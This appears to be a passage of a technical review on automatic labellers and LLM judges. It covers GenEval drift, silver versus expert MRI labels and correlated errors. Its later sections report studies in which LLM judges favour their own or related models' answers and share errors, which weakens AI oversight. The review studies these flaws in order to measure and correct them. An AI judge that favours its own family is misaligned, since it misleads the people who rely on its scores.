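The best judge agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other, although only 50 answers per language had a second human label. Calvo Figueras and colleagues chose this judge from six candidates using the same 400 answers, so its agreement figures are probably a little high. A comparison of Gemma and Llama judges found no clear sign that either favoured its own model family.

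For comparison, Lin and colleagues' figures for the largest UnifiedQA model imply a kappa of about 0.82. The drop to 0.74 might mean that labels from 2021 are less useful for newer systems, but the annotators and labellers were also different.

The judges for informativeness did much worse. Their agreement with people was very low on chat models because these models hardly ever gave an uninformative answer. Kappa was 0.78 on the one model without chat training.

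Calvo Figueras and colleagues also found faults in the benchmark that a better labeller would not fix. Llama 3 70B without chat training scored 44.2% for truth in English and 59.1% in Spanish. The Spanish score was higher because the benchmark counts uninformative replies such as "no comment" as true, and about a quarter of the model's Spanish answers were uninformative, compared with 4% in English.

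The correct answers can also become outdated. By one count, 529 of the 817 questions depend on time or place, and many concern American law or customs. A fine-tuned judge is trained on the answers that were correct in 2021, so if a law changes, the judge may reject the new correct answer until someone updates the labels and retrains it. A prompted judge that receives the reference answers needs only new references.

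TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version, which needs no labeller, is not a safe alternative. It matched human judgements less well than the Gemma judge did. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) replaced it in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* because a flaw could inflate scores.

### How labellers go out of date

The clearest measurements of an ageing labeller come from *GenEval*, a 2023 test of image generators that checks whether a generated picture matches a simple prompt, such as one asking for two objects in given colours. Unlike GPT-judge, its scorer was not fine-tuned on human verdicts. An object detector trained on ordinary photographs finds the objects, a second model, CLIP, identifies their colours, and a formula calculates their positions. At release, the scorer agreed with people on 83% of images.

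Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected over 23,000 new human judgements on images from eight generators for *GenEval 2*. The last column below, calculated here for comparison, shows the score from a hypothetical labeller with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity for every generator.

| Image generator | People | GenEval | Imaginary labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
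| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6% | 53.5% | 54.6% |
| Flux.1-dev | 73.1% | 62.9% | 66.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 75.2% | 69.8% | 67.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 77.0% | 69.6% | 68.9% |
| Bagel | 87.7% | 78.8% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4% | 81.4% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1% | 75.4% | 80.2% |

GenEval's scores were about right for the oldest generators but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. People ranked Gemini first, but it came third on GenEval. Papers in this field often report improvements of two or three points, so an error this large could easily hide a real improvement or produce a false one.

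Kamath and colleagues attribute the drift to changes in the images, on which the old detector and CLIP are no longer reliable. But constant error rates could alone account for much of the gap, because they make the strongest systems' scores too low, as in the first section's example of the imaginary labeller.

It can't be the whole explanation. Many generators do better when a language model first expands the prompt. With expanded prompts, people scored Flux at 95.3% and Qwen-Image at 94.8%, while GenEval scored them at 79.6% and 87.2%. If GenEval's error rates were the same for both models, its two scores would have been almost equal, so it must have underrated Flux's images more than Qwen-Image's.

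Newer judges also drift. Kamath and colleagues asked three vision-language models from the Qwen family, released between August 2024 and September 2025, whether images matched their prompts. They measured how reliably each judge scored correct images above wrong ones, a measure that doesn't depend on how many images are correct. All three did well on image generators older than themselves and worse on later ones. Asking a separate question about each object, attribute and relation reduced the decline, but Kamath and colleagues warn that this approach may also drift in time.

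Researchers still use the original scorer. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (November 2026) reports GenEval results with the official detector. *EPIC* (2026) reports GenEval results only as a secondary measure. In that paper, GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval had rejected and accepted 190 of them. No person checked those verdicts, but they fit the pattern in the human study.

Fine-tuned judges similarly become less accurate on answers from newer models. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a question. The questions were mathematics and multiple-choice, so the labels could come from an answer key. They trained the judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On the mathematics questions, accuracy fell for all three base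 models and all three training methods.

Retraining on the stronger models' answers always helped, by up to 7.6 percentage points, and the retrained judges were still nearly as good on the older answers. An evaluator may be able to update an old judge instead of training a new one. When Singh and colleagues trained the old judges further on newer answers, two of the three did about as well on those answers as judges trained on them from scratch.

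Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on questions they had not seen in training, even when the answers came from the same models. GPT-judge was never tested on unseen questions. An evaluator who adds questions to a benchmark would need new human labels for them as well.

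## The same outputs scored against expert and machine labels

The rough checks on VNLI-Critique and GPT-judge found no sign of circularity, but they compared scores across systems that differ in many ways besides their resemblance to the labeller. A cleaner test keeps one system's outputs fixed and changes only the labels. *False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026) did this with MRI scans of the neck.

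The study's models perform segmentation, marking every point of a scan as vertebra, disc or background, rather than captioning. The set-up still matches reference labelling, with a marked-up scan as the reference instead of a caption. An evaluator could run the same test with a captioning model fine-tuned on expert descriptions and a system trained on some of the same descriptions. The effect is easier to measure in segmentation because a formula can compare two marked areas exactly, while comparing captions usually requires an extra model.

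### Two labels for every test scan

The scans come from a public dataset of 1,255 neck MRI exams, which Zhou, Wiggins and colleagues (2025) described in *The Duke University Cervical Spine MRI Segmentation Dataset (CSpineSeg)*. About 40% of the exams have expert labels. A researcher without medical training drafted these, and one of six radiologists reviewed and corrected each draft. A model trained on the expert labels produced the labels for the other exams, and nobody reviewed those labels.

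Each exam therefore has a gold label or a silver label but never both. To get both for the same scans, Juni and colleagues trained two models:

- The labeller learned from 288 exams, all with expert labels.
- The system under evaluation learned from 798 exams, 318 with expert labels and 480 with the dataset's silver labels. Developers often mix labels like this to save money.

The labeller and the system had the same architecture and training recipe, and neither had seen the 76 expert-labelled exams kept for testing. Both models segmented those exams. Juni and colleagues used the labeller's segmentations as silver labels, then scored the system's output against both the silver labels and the expert labels.

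They used the Dice score, which measures the overlap between two marked areas:

Dice = 2 × shared area / (area marked by the system + area marked in the reference)

If an expert marks 100 points as disc and the system marks 90, and 80 of those points are marked by both, the Dice score is 160/190, or 0.84. A perfect match scores 1. Dice is equivalent to F1 applied to points in a scan. The scores below are averages over vertebrae and discs.

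| | Expert labels | Silver labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average Dice score | 0.897 | 0.973 |
| Spread of scores within groups (standard deviation) | 0.058 | 0.014 |
| Gap between the best and worst age groups (medians) | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| Significant fairness tests | 0 of 63 | 11 of 63 |

The system's output was identical in both columns, so the labels account for the whole difference. The system fell 0.103 short of a perfect score with expert labels and 0.027 short with silver labels. Silver labels also hid the worst cases, since every scan scored above 0.8 against them but at least one scored lower than that against the expert labels.

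Part of the 0.103 may come from variation between experts rather than error by the system. Each scan has only one expert label, so the study can't show how closely two experts would agree.

The dataset's own silver labels seem to raise scores by about as much. On the full test set of 228 exams, a third of them with expert labels, the system scored 0.947. It scored 0.897 on the expert-labelled third, so it must have averaged about 0.972 on the rest. Those exams may have been easier, but the figure is almost the same as the 0.973 in the table. A developer who reported 0.947 without separating the two kinds of label would overstate the system's agreement with experts by five points. (A point here is 0.01 on the Dice scale.)

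### How shared errors raise the score

Juni and colleagues explain the results by the training data that the two models have in common. The explanation has five steps:

1. The labeller and the system learn from overlapping sets of expert labels.
2. They pick up similar habits from those labels, including similar mistakes. For example, both might draw the edge of a disc slightly too far out.
3. On a new scan, the labeller's mistake becomes part of the reference. When the system makes the same mistake, the formula counts it as correct, and the score rises.
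4. The two models resemble each other on almost every scan, so the scores also vary less from one scan to the next.
5. With less variation, a statistical test can pick out a difference between groups that is too small to matter.

The system also trained on 480 silver labels from a model that had learned from the expert labels, so it may have inherited errors that way too. The two models' shared architecture could add to the resemblance. Juni and colleagues didn't test a labeller with a different architecture or one trained on other experts' labels, so their results don't show how much each of these factors contributed.

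Models can also agree with each other too closely even if they were not trained on the same expert labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of automatic judge agreed with each other more than with human labels when judging texts. Possible causes include similar training data, an overly literal reading of the instructions, a reluctance to give top marks, and unwritten conventions that the human raters followed, but the data don't show which of these were responsible.

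### How a tiny difference became significant

The study mainly aimed to find out whether the system worked equally well for patients of different sexes, races and ages. Juni and colleagues ran 63 tests, enough that some would look significant by chance, so they corrected the results. With silver labels, all 11 significant results concerned age. Patients aged 60 and over had the lowest scores with both kinds of label, probably because the spine degenerates with age and becomes harder to segment.

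The age difference was therefore real but very small. Silver labels made it look more certain and smaller, at 0.6 points instead of 2.7. Juni and colleagues call this "false confidence" and recommend that evaluators report the size of a gap as well as its significance.

The difference is smaller than the change from 0 to 11 suggests. The 11 tests are versions of one comparison, with patients split into two or three age groups and scored by Dice or by a variant that adjusts for structure size. The expert labels also came fairly close to the same result. For the split into three age groups, the reported test statistics imply p-values of about 0.03 with expert labels and 0.003 with silver labels before the correction. After the correction, the p-values were 0.27 and 0.026, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold.

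Less variation does not fully explain the change, so the silver labels must also have changed the order of the scans. The test compares the order of the scores, and shrinking every difference by the same factor would not change its result. The gap between age groups shrank by a factor of 4.5 and the spread within them by a factor of about four, so the gap did not grow relative to the spread. One likely reason the order changed is that expert labels contain quirks unrelated to age. If a radiologist draws one patient's discs generously, that scan drops in the order whatever the patient's age, and a machine-made reference removes this kind of noise.

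In the mixed test set of 228 exams, none of the 63 statistical tests was significant, although two thirds of the labels were silver. Combining labels that give scores of about 0.90 with labels that give scores of about 0.97 adds variation, which may have hidden the age difference again.

### A warning sign and its limits

Juni and colleagues suggest checking whether scores are both much higher and much more tightly grouped against silver labels than against expert labels. If they are, the labeller is probably too similar to the system to serve as an independent standard. In their study, the average rose from about 0.89 to 0.97 and the spread shrank to a quarter of its size. They leave setting a formal threshold to later work.

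Someone evaluating captions could apply the check to an audit sample, but only if the labels are graded scores. With "accept" and "reject" labels, the share of answers accepted completely determines the spread, so the spread adds no information beyond that share. High scores alone are weaker evidence that the labeller resembles the system, because a lenient labeller also gives high scores.

The study is small, with 76 test scans from one hospital system, about 20 of them from Black patients. It covers one part of the body and one model architecture. Every group's score was high, which left little room for real differences to appear. The silver labels were reconstructed because the dataset's original labelling model was unavailable. It is not known whether the effect would be as large on a harder task, such as describing a complex scene.

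### Looking for shared errors without experts

The check needs some expert labels. Without them, an evaluator can compare several models with one another, but this misses errors that the models share.

*In search of truth* (Giebeler, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2025) compared six segmentation models on 18 chest CT scans that had no expert labels. Four of the models sometimes merged neighbouring vertebrae or included parts of the wrong rib. All four had been trained on the same public dataset, whose labels have known faults. The other two, trained on different data or a corrected version of that dataset, agreed well on the vertebrae, with Dice scores above 0.90.

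Comparing the models worked here partly because the four made different mistakes on the same scans, even though they had learned from the same faulty labels. If all six had merged the same two vertebrae, they would have agreed and the error would have gone unnoticed. Differences between models can also be harmless. One model scored poorly on the heart because it defined the heart to exclude the large blood vessels that others included.

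For text, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) presents a check based on contradictions. Two models each judge a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they are both wrong about the false one, even if nobody knows which it is. In tests of 15 open models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Without human labels, the check could establish that at least 11% were false.

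The rest of the shared errors were consistent, with both models accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one. The check cannot distinguish these errors from correct answers, so it is least useful for a labeller that rarely contradicts itself, which is the kind an evaluator would normally choose.

### Silver labels that exaggerate a gap

Silver labels had a different effect in an earlier study of breast tumours. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) used 1,506 MRI scans, each with an expert label and a silver label. The model that produced the silver labels had the same type of architecture as the system but was trained on an outside dataset.

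When Parikh and colleagues compared the silver labels with expert ones, the silver labels for patients aged 40 or under reached a good standard only about 70% as often as those for patients aged 55 or over. In a companion audit, *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?* (2025), Parikh, Das and Feragen found that this age gap remained after they accounted for where the scans came from. Tumours in younger patients may be harder to outline because dense breast tissue obscures their edges.

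Parikh and colleagues then trained a system on expert labels for equal numbers of patients from three age groups, and scored its output against both expert and machine labels.

| Patients' age | Dice, expert labels | Dice, silver labels |
|---|---|---|
| 40 or under | 0.730 | 0.694 |
| 40 to 55 | 0.733 | 0.710 |
| 55 or over | 0.770 | 0.750 |
| All three groups | 0.745 | 0.718 |

The system did worse on younger patients with both expert and silver labels, but the gap between the youngest and oldest groups was 4.0 points with expert labels and 5.6 with silver labels. Silver labels lowered the youngest group's score by 3.6 points and the oldest group's by 2.0, so part of the 5.6-point gap came from errors in the labels.

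The warning sign from the neck study would not have revealed this problem. Scores against silver labels were lower on average and slightly more spread out, because the labeller had learned from other data and didn't share enough of the system's errors to inflate its scores. An evaluator would need to compare gold and silver labels within each age group to find it. For captioning, the equivalent groups might be photographs taken in poor light or X-rays from older machines.

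Training on silver labels can also create a real gap. When Parikh and colleagues trained the system on them instead, the gap measured against expert labels grew from 4.0 to 6.6 points.

Members of the same team have since tried to detect such bias without expert labels. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) train a model on part of a dataset and look for places in the rest where its confident predictions differ from the given labels. If this happens more often for one group of patients, that group's labels may be biased. But if the model has learned the bias, its predictions may match the biased labels, and some of the differences it does produce may be the model's own errors.

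### Silver labels that mark good systems down

A prompted labeller produced a much larger error in an experiment with text. In *Effective Proxy for Human Labeling*, Du, Advani and colleagues (2023) tested systems that extract key phrases from survey responses. They fine-tuned two models on human-labelled responses: XLM-R, a small multilingual model, and a version of GPT-3. GPT-4 then produced silver labels with 100 examples in its prompt. The table gives F1 scores, including GPT-4's own score against the human labels.

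| Language | XLM-R, human labels | XLM-R, silver labels | GPT-3, human labels | GPT-3, silver labels | GPT-4, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.705 | 0.392 | 0.480 | 0.410 | 0.427 |
| Spanish | 0.659 | 0.368 | 0.441 | 0.306 | 0.319 |
| French | 0.765 | 0.661 | 0.674 | 0.590 | 0.596 |
| Italian | 0.571 | 0.378 | 0.384 | 0.298 | 0.356 |

All eight silver scores were too low. In English, the silver labels also put GPT-3 slightly ahead of XLM-R, although XLM-R was far better by the human labels.

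The reason is in the last column, where GPT-4 matched the human labels less well than either system did in every language. Which words count as a key phrase is partly a matter of convention, and the fine-tuned systems had probably learned the annotators' conventions from thousands of examples, while GPT-4 was given only 100. When a system followed the convention and GPT-4 did not, scoring against GPT-4's labels counted the system's correct answer as an error.

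These models are long out of date, and a current one would probably do better with the same prompt, but the comparison that exposed the problem is still useful. Before using a labeller, an evaluator can score it and the systems on a small gold set. If the labeller does worse than the systems, its labels are a poor standard for them.

Du and colleagues had more success with agreement between near-copies of a model. They trained it several times from different random starting points and measured how often the copies agreed. Agreement alone doesn't show accuracy, as in the neck study, so they used languages with human labels to work out which F1 score usually went with each level of agreement. For XLM-R, the estimates were off by 2.5 points on average. But the error could be much larger. For GPT-3 in Japanese, the method predicted an F1 of 0.448, when the true figure was 0.160.

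### When a silver score is too high or too low

Whether silver labels raise or lower a score depends on how often the labeller and the system are wrong together. The arithmetic is simplest for yes/no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, when the evaluator compares the system's answer with the labeller's own:

silver score = 1 − system's error rate − labeller's error rate + 2 × share of questions both get wrong

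The last term is there because two wrong answers to a yes/no question always match. In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) simulated a system that is right 80% of the time and a reference that is right 90% of the time. The top and bottom rows below come from the simulation, and the middle row follows from the formula.

| How the errors overlap | Both wrong | Silver score |
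|---|---|---|
| By chance only | 2% | 74% |
| The system shares half of the labeller's errors | 5% | 80% |
| The system shares all of the labeller's errors | 10% | 90% |

The silver score is too high if the system shares more than half of the labeller's errors, and too low if it shares fewer. The score can't be off by more than the labeller's error rate, which is 10 points here, so a more accurate labeller lowers this limit in both directions.

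Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for the overlap. If the two error rates are p and q, and r is the correlation between the errors, then:

share both get wrong = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

With the error rates in Foody's simulation, this is 0.02 + 0.12r. The silver score is correct when r is 0.25, too low when r is smaller, and too high when r is larger. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 between the text answers of different models, though they measured it only on false claims. With an average at that level, an evaluator couldn't tell in advance whether a score would be too low or too high.

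Even when errors are correlated, silver labels can lower some systems' scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Kim and colleagues then used some of the models' answers as the answer key for the others. Each key overrated models less accurate than the one that supplied it and underrated more accurate models.

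A weak system also gets most of the questions that the labeller gets wrong wrong, often with the same answer. A strong system answers many of them correctly and loses a mark each time because its answer doesn't match the label. Silver labels of this kind therefore narrow the differences between systems, and they penalise a new system most when it is better than the labeller. Kim and colleagues recommend using human-checked answers to measure a judge's errors separately for each system it scores.

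## Whether a labeller favours answers from its own model family

In the neck study, the labeller and the system made similar mistakes because they had learned from many of the same expert labels. Models in one family may resemble each other for other reasons, such as a shared base model or similar wording. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) gave early evidence that language models favour their own text when judging answers. It is harder to establish whether this preference makes the scores wrong, because a model's own answers may be better.

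### Nine models and ten physicians

*Clinician-Level Agreement Without Clinical Caution* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians and language models as raters of the same medical answers. The study used 3,800 German exam questions, each a sentence with one gap. For example, one question asks what triggers Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, in two thirds of cases, and the answer is previous infections. Five models answered every question, which gave 19,000 answers. The questions were mostly hard, and for 80% of them no model's answer matched the reference answer word for word.

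The raters marked each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge it. They could see the reference answer but were told to use it only for orientation. Nine physicians all rated the same 200 questions. Two of them rated each remaining question, and a tenth physician settled disagreements. Nine prompted models, including the five that had written the answers, rated every answer.

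On the 200 shared questions, Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the others and found an average kappa of 0.709. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.694 against the physicians' majority, with a 95% interval from 0.619 to 0.754, so it may be as good as a typical physician or clearly worse. GPT-5.4 Mini reached 0.616, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 0.602, and the small model Gemma 3 4B 0.327.

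Physicians abstained more often on questions they found difficult. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never abstained, while Gemma 3 4B abstained on 6.4% of answers and Qwen3-4B on 4.2%. A labeller that never abstains can still agree well with experts overall, but an evaluator can't use abstentions to decide which of its answers to send to a physician. It is also unknown whether Gemma and Qwen abstained on answers they would have misjudged.

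To measure favouritism, Philipp and colleagues took each answer that a rater had written and compared the rater's score (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) with the average score from models outside its family:

self-preference = average of (rater's score − mean score from outside raters)

If a model accepts 70% of its own answers and outside raters accept 64% of them on average, its self-preference is 6 percentage points. The same calculation for a related model's answers gives a family preference.

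| Rater | Answers written by | Difference from outside raters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Itself | +16.3 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | +11.5 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5 Nano | +6.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B | Itself | −4.4 points |

Most of the other differences were also positive. One exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which gave Gemini 2.5 Flash lower scores than the outside raters did. A difference of six points could easily change the order of two similar systems.

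The formula has no value for an abstention. If the calculation treats abstentions as 0, they make a rater look harsher than it is, which might explain part of Qwen3-4B's negative result.

### Generosity and favouritism

All the raters judged the same answers, so differences in strictness can explain the results but differences in quality between systems can't. Suppose a rater accepts 50% of its own answers and outside raters accept 34% of them, a self-preference of 16 points. If its acceptance rate for an unrelated system's answers is also 14 points higher than the other raters', only 2 of the 16 points are specific to its own answers. Gemma 3 4B may be an example, since its low agreement with physicians suggests that it was a poor judge in general.

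The baseline also consists of models, not physicians. If physicians accept 60% of a system's answers and outside models accept only 50%, a rater that accepts the same 60% as the physicians will appear to favour the system by ten percentage points. Philipp and colleagues had physicians' verdicts on nearly all the answers, so comparing each rater with those verdicts would show whether it was too generous or was right to accept more answers than the other models did.

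Strict scoring can also hide favouritism. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another medical study, a GPT model called Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than other judges did, the most negative difference for any judge. Yet it ranked its own answers above 93.7% of the competing ones. Comparing how different judges ranked the same answers removes the effect of strictness, and on this measure every judge favoured its own answers, the two GPT judges most.

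Several other studies separate strictness from favouritism, with mixed results:

- *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measures how much more a judge prefers a related model than people do, then subtracts the same figure for six unrelated judges. The result was positive for most related pairs.
- *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, used a regression that allowed for each judge's strictness and each system's failure rate. Claude, Gemini and GPT judges were still modestly more lenient with their own families.
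- *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference among ten judges after similar adjustments. Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw preference for its own choices, but nearly every other judge rated those choices highly too.

### Questions the labeller cannot answer itself

A labeller may accept its own wrong answer simply because it doesn't know the right one. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models each answered all 200 questions. Three people judged each of the 1,200 answers, and the researchers left out the 14% without a clear verdict.

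Five of the models then acted as prompted judges. Krumdick and colleagues already knew which questions each judge had answered correctly, so they could calculate its agreement with people separately for the questions it got right and the ones it got wrong. The table gives this agreement as Cohen's kappa for judging one answer at a time.

| Judge | Question it got right: no reference | Question it got right: human reference | Question it got wrong: no reference | Question it got wrong: human reference |
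|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, the judges were of little use on questions they had answered wrongly themselves. A human-written reference largely fixed this and also helped on the other questions. A current model would answer more of the questions correctly than these older ones, but there will still be questions it can't answer.

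A reference helps only if it is correct. When GPT-4o wrote its own reference for a question it had got wrong, its kappa was 0.13, slightly lower than with no reference. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, references with a deliberate error reduced the judges' average kappa from 0.46 to 0.21. GPT-4o's own answers, once people had confirmed them, raised the average to 0.61, compared with 0.69 for human references. This suggests that experts could check a captioning model's descriptions instead of writing new references, but that an unchecked description may be worse than no reference.

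The judges also accepted wrong answers more often when the answers were their own. A judge's own wrong answers always come from questions it got wrong, where it is a poor judge of anyone's answer, so this difference could arise without favouritism.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They had each judge choose between its own answer and a better one, then replaced its answer with one of equal quality from another model. If the judge picks the other model's answer just as often, it isn't favouring itself. Across 16 models and nine datasets, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

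On a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 70B chose its own wrong answer 28% of the time but chose another model's wrong answer slightly more often. Qwen2.5 72B chose its own 54% of the time, 20 percentage points more often than it chose another model's. The Qwen result is evidence of favouritism, although it comes from only 20 problems. About half of the original findings remained statistically significant. For open-ended tasks, other language models decided which answer was better, so some of the verdicts behind these figures may be wrong.

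A strong model may also be right to prefer its own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, largely because those answers were better. They still sometimes preferred their own answers when those were wrong.

Self-preference can reverse when a judge is told who wrote each text. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had three models choose the best of three blog posts, one by each model. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose its own post 45% of the time when the models' names were hidden and 11% when they were shown. The test covered only ten titles, but hiding the systems' names is an easy precaution.

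### Similar errors in different families

Choosing a labeller from another developer may not be enough to prevent favouritism. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured the similarity of two models by how much more often they choose the same answers to multiple-choice questions than their accuracy would predict.

The formula is the same as for Cohen's kappa, except that the expected agreement comes from the two models' accuracy. Suppose each is right on 60% of questions with four options. If their errors are independent, both are right 0.60 × 0.60 = 36% of the time. Both are wrong 16% of the time, and in a third of those cases they choose the same wrong option. Expected agreement is therefore about 41%. If the models actually agree on 70% of questions, their similarity is (0.70 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.49. Goel and colleagues'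 full measure, CAPA, also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

One study measured the similarity between nine judge models and 39 other models on 8,707 questions. The models then answered the same questions in their own words, and the judges marked the answers without a key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score.

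More accurate models also tend to resemble a capable judge, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 across the nine judges but remained significant for each. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B, which had answered 41% of the multiple-choice versions correctly. It accepted 67% of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B, which had answered 51% correctly.

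Shared errors alone could produce this result, even if the judge doesn't recognise answers from a related model or prefer their style. Goel and colleagues also found that models' errors became more similar as the models became more capable, including across developers. A difference in developer is therefore weak evidence that the labeller's errors are independent of the answering model's, and it is better to measure how much their errors overlap on questions with gold labels.

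### When a relative of the labeller wrote the training data

A system can also resemble a labeller because it learned from text generated by the labeller or a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a copy of Mistral 7B, a small model, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the resulting systems against each other on two public benchmarks. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 14B as the small model.

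Li and colleagues' leakage score is the percentage by which a system's win rate under the judge that wrote its training data exceeds its average win rate under two judges. Suppose a system trained on GPT-4o's answers wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. Its average is 50%, and 60% is a fifth higher than that, so the leakage is 20%. They then average this figure with the other system's, calculated the same way.

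With GPT-4o and Gemini as judges, the score was 23.6% for Mistral and 27.9% for Qwen. If the systems were evenly matched, a score of 23.6% would mean that a system won about 62% of the time with its related judge and 38% with the other. With GPT-4o and Llama as judges, the scores were only −0.1% and 1.7%. Because the score compares two judges, a value near zero may mean that neither favours its own system, or that the two have similar preferences.

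Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, starting with the Mistral systems trained on answers from GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The data came from a model fine-tuned on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

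Leakage also grew with the share of the training data that came from the related model, and Li and colleagues found no share small enough to be safe. It also depended on the training method, falling to 5.2% when the large models only chose between pairs of answers instead of writing them.

The preference seems to depend largely on style. The judges could not reliably recognise answers from systems trained on their own text, but a small classifier was 82% accurate at identifying which of three systems had written an answer. In a later test of the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, leakage fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after another model rewrote the answers to remove their characteristic style while keeping the content.

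The main experiments had no human verdicts, so they show that the judges differed but not whose verdicts were closer to people's. The effect on one leaderboard was small, with three Vicuna models ranking an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model judges, than on LMArena, where people vote. Li and colleagues treat the Vicuna models as related to GPT-4 through their training data, but three models are too few to establish that this relation caused the difference.

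### A trained grader from the same developer

The studies above used prompted judges, but *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, has a grader trained to imitate experts. The benchmark contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, of which 220 were released. For those 220, experts in each occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. A comparison took over an hour on average, so the team trained the grader, which is based on GPT-5.

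The grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. In both figures, a case where one side calls a tie and the other picks a winner counts as half an agreement. Even a grader that called everything a tie would score at least 50%, so 65.7% is less impressive than it may look. Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded 12 tasks the grader could not handle reliably, such as those that needed internet access.

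The grader agreed with experts less on work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with models' known tendency to favour their own answers. The decline is probably also partly due to the strength of these models, since experts agreed less with each other about strong models, whose work is harder to tell apart from a professional's. But the grader came closest to the experts' level of agreement on models from other developers, which suggests that model family played some part.

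Lower agreement alone doesn't show whether the grader overrated OpenAI's models, underrated them or made more random errors. To find out, an evaluator would need to compare each system's win rate from the grader with its win rate from the experts. The team still recommends expert grading and doesn't consider the grader a full substitute.

### Captioning models that share parts

The closest evidence on captions comes from *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026). Each of twelve vision-language models wrote one-sentence captions for 4,500 images, then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written references and once without. Koyama and colleagues adjusted each judge's scores to the same average and spread to remove differences in strictness. They then compared the judges' adjusted scores for the same model's captions, so differences in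 caption quality did not affect the comparison.

All twelve models scored their own captions higher than the average judge did, both with and without references. In one caption, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook pieces of wood for beehives and described a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. It gave this caption a perfect score, while most other judges scored it below their own average.

InternVL2.5-8B had the strongest self-preference, at 3.02 standard deviations above the average judge. The highest possible value with twelve judges is about 3.3, so it was almost alone in how highly it rated its own captions. But standard deviations don't show how many points the captions gained, because a very small difference can be several standard deviations if all the judges nearly agree.

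Human references didn't reliably reduce self-preference. With references, it fell from 1.08 to 0.55 for GPT-4o but rose from 1.84 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Krumdick and colleagues' tests, references supplied a correct answer the judge lacked. A caption has no single correct wording, so a reference caption may leave more room for the judge's own preferences.

Some models also favoured related models. Four models built on Qwen language models rated one another above average in nine of 12 cases. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, one of which reuses its connector (the part that passes information from the image encoder to the language model) and some of its training data. Koyama and colleagues suspect that shared connectors and data caused these preferences, but they didn't test this by replacing either one. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favoured each other, although they come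 from different developers.

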